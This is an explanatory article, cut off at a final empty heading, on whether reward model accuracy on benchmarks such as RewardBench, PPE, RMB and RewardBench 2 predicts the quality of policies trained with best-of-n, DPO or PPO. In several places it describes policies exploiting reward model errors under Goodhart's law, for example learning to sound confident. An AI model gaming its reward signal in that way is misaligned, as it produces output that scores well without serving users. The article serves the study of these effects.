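# Does reward model accuracy predict alignment results? The reception of Xueru Wen's "Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?"

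## Reward model accuracy and what Wen and colleagues found about it

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and developers train it to approximate human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, known as the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test items on which it gives the preferred response the highest score. With two responses per item, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

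Accuracy is easy to measure, and public leaderboards rank reward models by it. But developers ultimately want good downstream performance, meaning good responses from the policy once they have used the reward model to train it or to select among its outputs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked how well accuracy predicts that performance. The paper appeared online in October 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its ten authors, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, found that accuracy and downstream performance tend to rise together, but that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to policies of quite different quality.

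### What a reward model does

Training a reward model starts with comparisons. Human labellers see a prompt and, most often, two responses, and they pick the better one. The preferred response is the "chosen" one and the other is "rejected". Developers then copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until that number tends to be higher for chosen responses. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

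P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Accuracy ignores this difference. Either lead counts as one correct answer if it points the right way.

Developers can use a finished reward model in several ways. In best-of-n sampling (BoN), the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly updates the policy on its own scored responses to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a KL penalty to PPO, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses and needs no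 separate reward model, though developers may use one to pick the pairs. A policy trained with DPO also contains an implicit reward model, which scores a response higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the starting model.

This kind of optimization moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noted that reward models are typically inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, which the policy learns to produce. A fixed test set may contain few such responses.

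### The original RewardBench

The best-known test set of this type is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI and introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Before it, developers mostly tested reward models on data left over from earlier RLHF projects. Human annotators disagree so often in those sets that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%. Lambert and colleagues instead collected pairs of responses in which one is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug in its code or a wrong fact.

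Each item is a trio of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. The core of the benchmark has 2,985 trios in four sections:

- Chat (358 trios) pairs good answers to open-ended requests with clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
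- Safety (740) rewards refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, and also rewards answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a model's wrong ones.

A fifth section averages results on the older test sets and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score. In the Reasoning section, the mathematics items get extra weight so that code and mathematics count equally.

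Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models. The best open model in their 2024 ranking, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. They left open what such a score meant for training a policy. In their conclusion, they called correlating RewardBench performance with usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step" and reported that first experiments with BoN and PPO were under way. The leaderboard was therefore in use before anyone had linked its scores to training results.

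### Ninety pairs of reward models

The direct way to evaluate a reward model is to optimize a policy with it and examine the policy. Wen and colleagues find this unsatisfactory as a routine test because it is expensive and because, when the policy turns out badly, one can't tell whether the reward model or the optimization was at fault. They wanted to know how far accuracy could replace it. Studying that question requires many reward models of known quality and a true standard of preference, but nobody can query human preference millions of times. They therefore used a simulation in which a "golden" reward model represents true human preference and a "proxy" reward model serves as its imperfect substitute.

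Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets and filtered them to 112,400 single-turn items, holding back 7,052 for validation. They made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of its labels flipped, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses were swapped. They nested the flips, so a version with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% disagree on 10% of the labels. They then trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

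Each of the ten reward models then served in turn as the golden model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 golden–proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy here is how often it ranks two RewardBench responses in the same order as the golden model does. This measure doesn't use RewardBench's own verified labels.

They again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and optimized it towards each of the ten reward models, once with BoN and once with PPO, using the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. For BoN they set n to 1,280, which required sampling and scoring about 35 million responses. For PPO they set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policy close to its starting point.

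The design lets the researchers vary the quality of a reward model while holding nearly everything else fixed. It also makes the sample effectively smaller than 90 pairs, because all of them come from ten reward models and, for each algorithm, ten optimized policies. Accuracy is also symmetrical, since model A agrees with model B as often as B agrees with A, so the 90 points have at most 45 distinct accuracy values.

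### The normalised drop ratio

The quantity that accuracy should predict is policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing against the proxy instead of the golden reward. A formal definition compares the policy with the best one possible at the same distance from the starting model. Nobody can compute that best policy, so Wen and colleagues use an estimate that they call the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

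NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the average golden reward of a policy's responses, π₀ is the policy before optimization, π is the policy optimized towards the proxy, and π* is the policy optimized towards the golden model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy has an average golden reward of 1.0. Optimizing towards the golden model raises this to 3.0, and optimizing towards a proxy raises it to 2.5. The ratio is (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, so optimizing towards the proxy produced three quarters of the gain from optimizing towards the golden model. If optimizing towards the proxy had lowered the average golden reward to 0.8, the ratio would be −0.1.

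A higher NDR therefore means less loss. Wen and colleagues report a positive correlation between accuracy and NDR, which means that more accurate proxies preserve more of the achievable gain. The paper's wording can mislead because it calls NDR a measure of regret, and a positive correlation between accuracy and regret would normally mean that better reward models lead to greater loss.

### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

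The main measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the reward models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.753 for BoN and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and Kendall's, which compares the order of every pair of cases. Finally, they use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) to measure how well accuracy identifies the proxy that produces the best policy. To calculate it, they take the proxy with the highest accuracy, find the rank of the resulting policy among its rivals, and average one divided by that rank. An MRR of 1 would mean that the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and picking at random among nine proxies would give about 0.31.

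| Optimization | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoN, n = 1,280 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.633 |
| PPO, no KL penalty, main experiment | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.465 | 0.517 |
| PPO, no KL penalty, appendix | 0.484 | 0.698 | 0.398 | 0.516 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.01, appendix | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.374 | 0.495 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05, appendix | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.549 | 0.396 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.10, appendix | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.493 | 0.375 |

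In the abstract, Wen and colleagues call this a "weak positive correlation", and their conference slides also use the word "weak". That is an odd choice, since most conventions would class 0.75 as strong and 0.61 as at least moderate. In the main experiment, accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in NDR under BoN and 41% under PPO, based on the squared Pearson correlations.

Among proxies of similar accuracy, accuracy is only a weak guide to results, and policies optimized towards them ended up with quite different ratios. With proxies whose accuracy lay roughly between 0.7 and 0.8, the golden reward held up well under one golden model and fell noticeably under another. Wen and colleagues attribute this to different forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimize for it. Someone choosing between a reward model at 60% and one at 90% could rely on accuracy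 with some confidence. Choosing between two neighbours on a leaderboard is harder, and the overall correlation overstates how much accuracy helps there because it comes from models spread over a range of noise levels.

PPO was harder to predict than BoN on every measure in the main experiment. Wen and colleagues expected this, since BoN only selects among responses from the starting policy, while PPO changes the policy itself and can move it much further from where it started. A repeat of the analysis in the appendix, with the same reward models at several strengths of KL penalty, makes the PPO figure look less certain. At zero penalty, the Spearman correlation is 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main table. They do not explain the drop. The Pearson correlation rises from 0.640 to 0.698. If two analyses under the same nominal settings can differ by 0.13, small differences between PPO correlations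 elsewhere in the paper deserve little weight.

The same appendix offers some evidence that a moderate KL penalty makes PPO more predictable. Spearman's correlation rises to 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05, then slips to 0.627 at 0.10. Wen and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps optimization local and stable, much as in BoN, until it becomes strong enough to stop the reward from rising. As the penalty increased, accuracy became somewhat better at ranking the policies overall but worse at identifying the best one, with MRR falling from 0.516 to 0.375. At a penalty of 0.5, training could collapse.

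### Better ways to measure accuracy

Accuracy depends on the test items as well as the reward model, and much of the paper is about which items make it more informative. Responses from the policy that the developer means to optimize did not consistently work better than RewardBench's original mixture, which bears on a later debate over on-policy test data.

The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues collected many responses to each prompt, ranked them by golden reward, and built test sets by drawing the chosen and rejected responses from different parts of the ranking. The best test set depended on how the reward model was used. For BoN, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best test sets paired a chosen response near the top with a rejected one from the middle. They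 reason that PPO pushes the policy harder, moving its responses into the high-reward region, where the proxy's mistakes then do more harm.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the type of prompt. Under BoN, accuracy on code prompts had a correlation of 0.717 with results on code but only 0.244 with results on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with mathematics results, and no other category exceeded 0.343. The matching category was not always the best predictor, since accuracy on Chat Hard had a higher correlation with results on ordinary chat (0.682) than accuracy on ordinary chat did (0.529). The pattern did not hold under PPO, where even mathematics accuracy had a correlation of just 0.145 with mathematics results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training, when one policy learns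 from all of them at once.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts of the same category. Paraphrasing barely changed the correlation for BoN, but for PPO the Spearman correlation weakened steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts rose. Accuracy will therefore probably be a poorer guide than the main correlations suggest for developers whose users ask different things from the benchmark's prompts.

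Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more responses per prompt. Five responses yield ten pairs instead of one and allow measures that compare whole rankings. Going from two responses to five raised the Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR from 0.635 to 0.656 for BoN and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the reported spread of the two-response figures across 64 resampled test sets (±0.039 and ±0.047). The ξ coefficient, a rank statistic, did better, at 0.677 and 0.688. Expected calibration error, a common check on whether a model's confidence matches its success rate, showed no significant relation to the outcome.

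Another reason for caution about the five-response result is that RewardBench's original pairs, with two responses per prompt, gave 0.753 for BoN, well above any result from five newly sampled responses. For PPO, the five-response sets scored higher, at 0.671 against 0.610 for the pairs. So the choice of responses can matter more than their number, at least for BoN.

More responses also cost more, so Wen and colleagues tested whether it would be better to spend the money on extra prompts. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise judgments annotators would have to make and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes. More responses still helped with BoN, but the trend was different with PPO. The slides recommend extra responses under a fixed budget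 without distinguishing between the two algorithms.

### Beyond flipped labels

The main experiment is narrow, which limits how far its results generalize. The golden models, the proxies and the policy all start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the golden preferences are simulated. The proxies' errors come mostly from randomly flipped labels, whereas the errors of real reward models are often systematic. Casper and colleagues describe one way this can happen. If confident-sounding answers tend to be the correct ones in a base model's output, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and the policy learns to sound confident. Random flips create no such pattern for a policy to exploit, so two reward models with equal accuracy could differ greatly in how exploitable their errors are.

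Wen and colleagues ran further checks in the appendix using best-of-n sampling (BoN). In one, they trained reward models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In another, they kept the model fixed and increased the amount of training data in steps of a tenth. The correlation between accuracy and policy regret was much lower among the models that differed in data than among those that differed in size. They tentatively suggest that the models in the data experiment were too similar in accuracy for it to distinguish them. Models at the top of a leaderboard are in a similar position, so this is the appendix result most relevant to how people use leaderboards.

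Wen and colleagues also tested public reward models outside the simulation, using their ordinary RewardBench scores. Each model selected the best of 32 responses from Llama-3-Instruct to each question in MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and GPT-4o graded the selected responses. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to get higher MT-Bench scores, but models of similar accuracy again varied in their results. This test covers reward models built for actual use, including any systematic errors they had. It still relies on a language model as the judge, and it covers only BoN with 32 samples, which optimizes far less strongly than PPO without a penalty.

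## Benchmarks checked against downstream results: PPE, RMB and RewardBench 2

In October 2024, the month in which Wen and colleagues posted their paper, two other groups posted new reward model benchmarks and compared the scores with downstream performance. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) came from the University of California, Berkeley, and RMB came mainly from Fudan University. The three papers were developed in parallel, and all appeared at ICLR 2025. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced another benchmark, RM-Bench, in October 2024 and also complained that scores on existing benchmarks correlate poorly with policy performance. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025, and its developers could draw on all of this work.

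### PPE: nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built PPE from two kinds of test data. The first consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and pick the better response. The second consists of 2,555 questions from established tests of mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Each question comes with 32 responses from one language model, and a program can check which are correct.

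To find out which measurements matter, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all. The response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response in a DPO training pair. For the rejected response, the researchers drew a rank at random, the same for every reward model, and used the response at that rank. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting dataset, so the copies differed only in which reward model had been used to build their training data.

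The nine copies were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 alongside unmodified Llama models, and visitors learned a model's name only after voting. The 12,190 votes give each model an Arena score. The best and worst of the nine are 44 points apart, so people would prefer the best one's response to the worst one's about 56% of the time.

| Reward model behind the policy | Arena score | Accuracy on PPE's human votes |
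|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% |

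Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ten points either way. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the released model, but their intervals overlap with that model's, so the cautious conclusion is that training with those reward models made no difference voters could notice. Reward model size did not predict the results either. The reward model with 340 billion parameters finished last, and the smaller InternLM2 model beat the larger one by 31 points.

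Frick and colleagues found that, among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The negative sign of this correlation deserves little weight because they had picked the models from the top of the leaderboard, and within a narrow range of scores, chance can easily make a weak positive correlation negative. The result still suggests that RewardBench scores are a poor guide for choosing among the top models, and it agrees with what Wen and colleagues found for proxies of similar accuracy.

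PPE's own measures did much better, reaching a correlation of 77% with the Arena scores. Of the measures that use human votes, plain accuracy was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues also tried measures that combine a reward model's judgments into a ranking of the 20 language models in the data and compare that ranking with the human one. These had almost no relation to the outcome. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any dedicated reward model tested, yet the model had the lowest accuracy on individual votes and its policy tied for second-last among the nine. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it is more fine-grained. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena's blog post about PPE, concludes that accuracy may suit training, where the reward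 model must rank single responses, and rank correlation may suit the evaluation of whole models.

RewardBench also scores reward models by accuracy. Accuracy measured on PPE's votes predicted downstream results, but accuracy measured on RewardBench's pairs did not, which suggests that the problem lay more in RewardBench's test data than in the metric. Frick and colleagues argue that benchmarks often create rejected responses artificially, by damaging a good response or altering the prompt, and that reward models are rarely trained on such errors.

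Part of PPE's advantage may come from the close match between its test data and the outcome it is meant to predict. Chatbot Arena supplied the test votes, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final scores for the policies. A developer with different users may find a weaker correlation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures didn't change.

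Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted its policy's score better than its average result did. They put the categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, on a common scale and summarized each reward model by its lower results. This raised the correlation between accuracy and policy score to as much as 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, even if the model is strong elsewhere.

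All of these correlations rest on nine data points, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and category, and the best of many will usually look better than it would on new models. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score, calculated from the table above, is about 0.71 for all nine reward models but only 0.28 without the two Athene models, which four of PPE's nine authors helped to develop. The experiment also covers only one base model and only DPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

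### RMB: picking a winner from a list

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB* because they thought that existing benchmarks covered too few situations and that comparing two responses was too unlike what a reward model does in practice. They collected prompts from real users, mostly from a public archive of chatbot conversations, and sorted them into 49 scenarios. Thirty-seven test helpfulness, in tasks such as translation, role play and fixing code, and 12 test harmlessness, in areas such as privacy and self-harm. Fourteen language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 then listed the features that a good response to each prompt should have and rated every response from 1 to 5 against that list. In the harmlessness scenarios, a plain refusal doesn't automatically win, because if two responses are equally safe, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher rating.

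These ratings yield about 17,000 pairs and 3,786 longer lists. Each list has one winner and at least two lower-rated responses, and the reward model passes only if it scores the winner above all of them. A reward model that ranked any pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 64% of lists with two losers and 51% of lists with three. GPT-4o, which topped the leaderboard when prompted to act as a judge, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

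Reward models' scores are further apart on the lists, which makes differences between models easier to see. The two tests rank the models similarly for helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but less so for harmlessness, where the correlation is 0.65.

Zhou and colleagues checked both tests against best-of-n sampling. Each reward model picked the best of five responses, and the researchers graded its picks on four external test sets. MixEval and its harder version contain questions with known answers, Arena-Hard contains difficult user requests, and AdvBench contains harmful requests. The responses came from policies ranging from 6-billion-parameter models to much larger ones such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one condition, they came from five different small models. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and results on each external test.

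RMB scores correlated positively with the results across these tests, and the lists generally correlated more strongly than the pairs. RewardBench correlated poorly. Zhou and colleagues plot the correlations as bars without printing the values, but their summary chart's scale stops at 0.6, so the agreement is at most moderate. Their leaderboard lists eight reward models of the kind they used in this check. With eight models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The evidence that RMB predicts results better than RewardBench is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

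Zhou and colleagues also left the models at the top of RMB's leaderboard out of the check. These general-purpose language models write a verdict instead of producing a score, and running them on best-of-n would require too much AI feedback. They did not try PPO either, which they describe as slow and unstable.

Label errors may also weaken the benchmark. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of doubtful labels by having two large language models judge each pair ten times and giving more weight to pairs with consistent verdicts. This did not improve the correlation with downstream results. They suspect the weighting favoured easy pairs and so made the benchmark less demanding.

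### RewardBench 2: one right answer in four

Lambert and other researchers at the Allen Institute for AI returned to the problem in 2025. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the original test with 1,865 new items, and a version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *RewardEval*. The items fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 items) has rejected responses with factual errors, some of them subtle.
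- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a checkable demand to the prompt, such as answering without the letter u.
- Math (183) uses questions from real users, from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety (450) tests whether the reward model prefers the right decision to comply or refuse.
- Focus (495) pairs a relevant response with others that answer a slightly different question.
- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

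In every RewardBench 2 subset except Ties, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses, which leaves more room between chance and the best models' scores. In Ties, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring one correct answer much higher than another.

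About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from users. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests researchers use to grade policies, as PPE's correctness data does, so a high correlation with downstream results could partly reflect that overlap. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agree less closely for public reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. They see this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the first leaderboard.

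### A strong result for best-of-n

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling, far more than either of the earlier groups. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual recall, instruction following and general reasoning, and each reward model chose one response per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's choices had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. Wen and colleagues had found a similar but weaker correlation, about 0.75, in their simulation.

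Several features of the experiment make a high correlation more likely. The reward model picks the best of four responses in the benchmark and the best of 16 in the downstream task, so the two tasks are nearly the same. The 113 reward models also vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but so many of their responses were already correct that the reward models had little to choose between. They chose the weaker Tulu model because it gave a clearer signal. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore overstate what developers with stronger policies would see.

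### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues then trained the Tulu model with PPO 17 times, each time with a different one of their own reward models. They set a KL penalty of 0.05 and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. The table below groups the 17 reward models by how they relate to the policy. The best-of-n and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

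| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, intact labels, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

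The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model. The lowest scorer, at 6.1, preferred wrong answers so consistently that it did far worse than chance, and PPO with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Above a modest benchmark score, however, PPO results level off. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the one with the second-lowest benchmark score (55.5) gave the best PPO result (60.7). The highest scorer (68.5) gave 59.8, and the lowest of the nine (49.8) gave 60.2.

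For the nine models in this group, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26, compared with 0.71 for best-of-n. The negative sign is probably not meaningful, because the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Across all 17 runs, the correlation with PPO is about 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model.

The design may exaggerate the levelling off. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so a policy that improved and then got worse would be reported at its peak. They also used a KL penalty, which Wen and colleagues left out of their main experiment. Both choices are sensible, but they hide some of the damage a flawed reward model could do.

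### When the reward model comes from another lineage

The three reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the last row of the table, produced the most surprising results. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among finished responses, but they were poor training signals for PPO. One raised the policy's score by just 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

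Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated in PPO. It remains unknown how a reward model from an entirely separate model family would perform in this setup.

The drop was smaller when the reward model shared the policy's lineage but had learned only from Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. This suggests that results depend on how well the reward model judges the policy's own responses to the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues don't establish the mechanism. In a separate analysis, they found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but they don't present this as the cause. They also mention reward variance,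 meaning how widely the scores spread over a policy's likely responses, as a factor that accuracy doesn't measure.

Using a different benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. The same three reward models were also the top three of the 17 on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness data. Across the 17, scores on any two of the benchmarks Malik and colleagues compared correlated at between 0.89 and 0.98, though the very bad reward models inflate these figures.

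### What votes, best-of-n and PPO can each show

Each of the three research groups chose how to use the reward model and how to judge the result. Frick and colleagues trained policies with DPO and judged them by human votes. Zhou and colleagues judged best-of-n outputs with automated tests. Malik and colleagues used automated tests for both best-of-n and PPO. None of them asked people to compare policies trained with PPO, which would be the closest match to the original purpose of RLHF.

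Human votes capture qualities such as tone and clarity that a test with fixed answers doesn't measure. But voters also reward style, and precise scores are expensive because they need so many votes. Even with more than 12,000 votes, each PPE score had an interval of about ten points either side. Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can miss changes that users care about. If scores level off on nine such tests, that doesn't prove people would find the policies equally good.

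Best-of-n requires no training, so researchers can test many more reward models with it. It is the right check for a developer who plans to use a reward model to select responses. The results for the Llama-based reward models show how misleading best-of-n can be as a substitute for PPO.

DPO on the policy's own responses, as in PPE, lies between the two. The policy learns only from responses it generated before training began. Lineage may matter less here. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than the Llama policy it helped train, yet that policy ranked third of nine. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of the three groups tested the same reward models with both DPO and PPO.

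## Why accuracy alone falls short: theory and controlled experiments

One source of the loss that Wen and colleagues measured is random error. The responses that a noisy reward model scores highest tend to be ones it overrated by chance. This effect is regressional Goodhart, the most basic form of Goodhart's law. Wen and colleagues calculated how accuracy would relate to overoptimization if this were the only effect, then compared that prediction with their best-of-n results.

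### What random error alone would do

In the calculation, the proxy's score for a response is

r = r* + z,

where r* is the golden score and z is an independent error. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. Accuracy is the probability that r and r* put two random responses in the same order. Wen and colleagues write this as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a closed form, which their paper doesn't give:

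accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ_r/σ)/π.

To see why, we can rescale the difference between the two golden scores and the difference between the two errors to the same spread, then treat them as the coordinates of a point. This point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The proxy gets the order wrong only when the error difference has the opposite sign from the golden difference and is large enough to outweigh it. Those cases fill a fixed range of angles.

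The other quantity is the share of the proxy's gain that is real. If optimization raises the average proxy score by some amount, the average golden score rises by that amount multiplied by

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

Wen and colleagues call this ratio the degree of overoptimization, although a higher value means less overoptimization. If the golden scores and the errors have equal spreads, accuracy is 75%, because arctan(1) is π/4, and the golden share is one half. When a policy's proxy score rises by two points, its golden score then rises by one. The share is only about 0.10 at 60% accuracy and about 0.90 at 90% accuracy.

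Both formulas depend only on the ratio σ_r/σ, so two reward models with the same accuracy would have the same degree of overoptimization under this kind of noise. The share also stays constant however hard one optimizes, so the golden reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Any evidence against accuracy therefore has to come from the measurements rather than the derivation.

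In the best-of-n results, some golden–proxy pairs lay far from the predicted curve. Independent normal noise also can't explain why optimizing against nearly every proxy lowered the golden reward when the golden model was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Wen and colleagues don't identify which other forms of Goodhart's law contributed.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cite Wen's result and propose a property that accuracy misses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, by an amount that depends on how far each score is from the average.

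Suppose one reward model gives four likely responses scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0. Both rank the responses identically, but the first barely changes the policy. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains the extreme case, in which identical scores give the policy no information about which response was better.

Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over the responses that the policy is likely to write. When variance is low, small changes to the starting policy barely change the average reward, which training is meant to increase.

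Razin and colleagues prove that as variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward. Earlier work had linked low variance to a small gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas developers estimate gradients from samples.

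*MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, contains a theorem in the other direction. For a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Improvement here means a higher reward model score, which doesn't guarantee a better response.

Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems about the choice of reward model, using a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve such a policy, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast because it scores one excellent response much higher than everything else. This proves that such reward models can exist, but it doesn't show that accurate ones are usually slow. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and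 others don't.

The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the first model's favoured response will get almost only identical scores from that model, but it may learn quickly from the second. A single leaderboard can't show this, because it ranks reward models without reference to any policy. The theorem might also partly explain the lineage effect in RewardBench 2, though nobody has shown that variance caused it.

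Developers can't fix low variance by multiplying all the scores by a constant, because this also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. It also didn't change the trends in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests. They therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance.

### The Pythia-2.8B experiment

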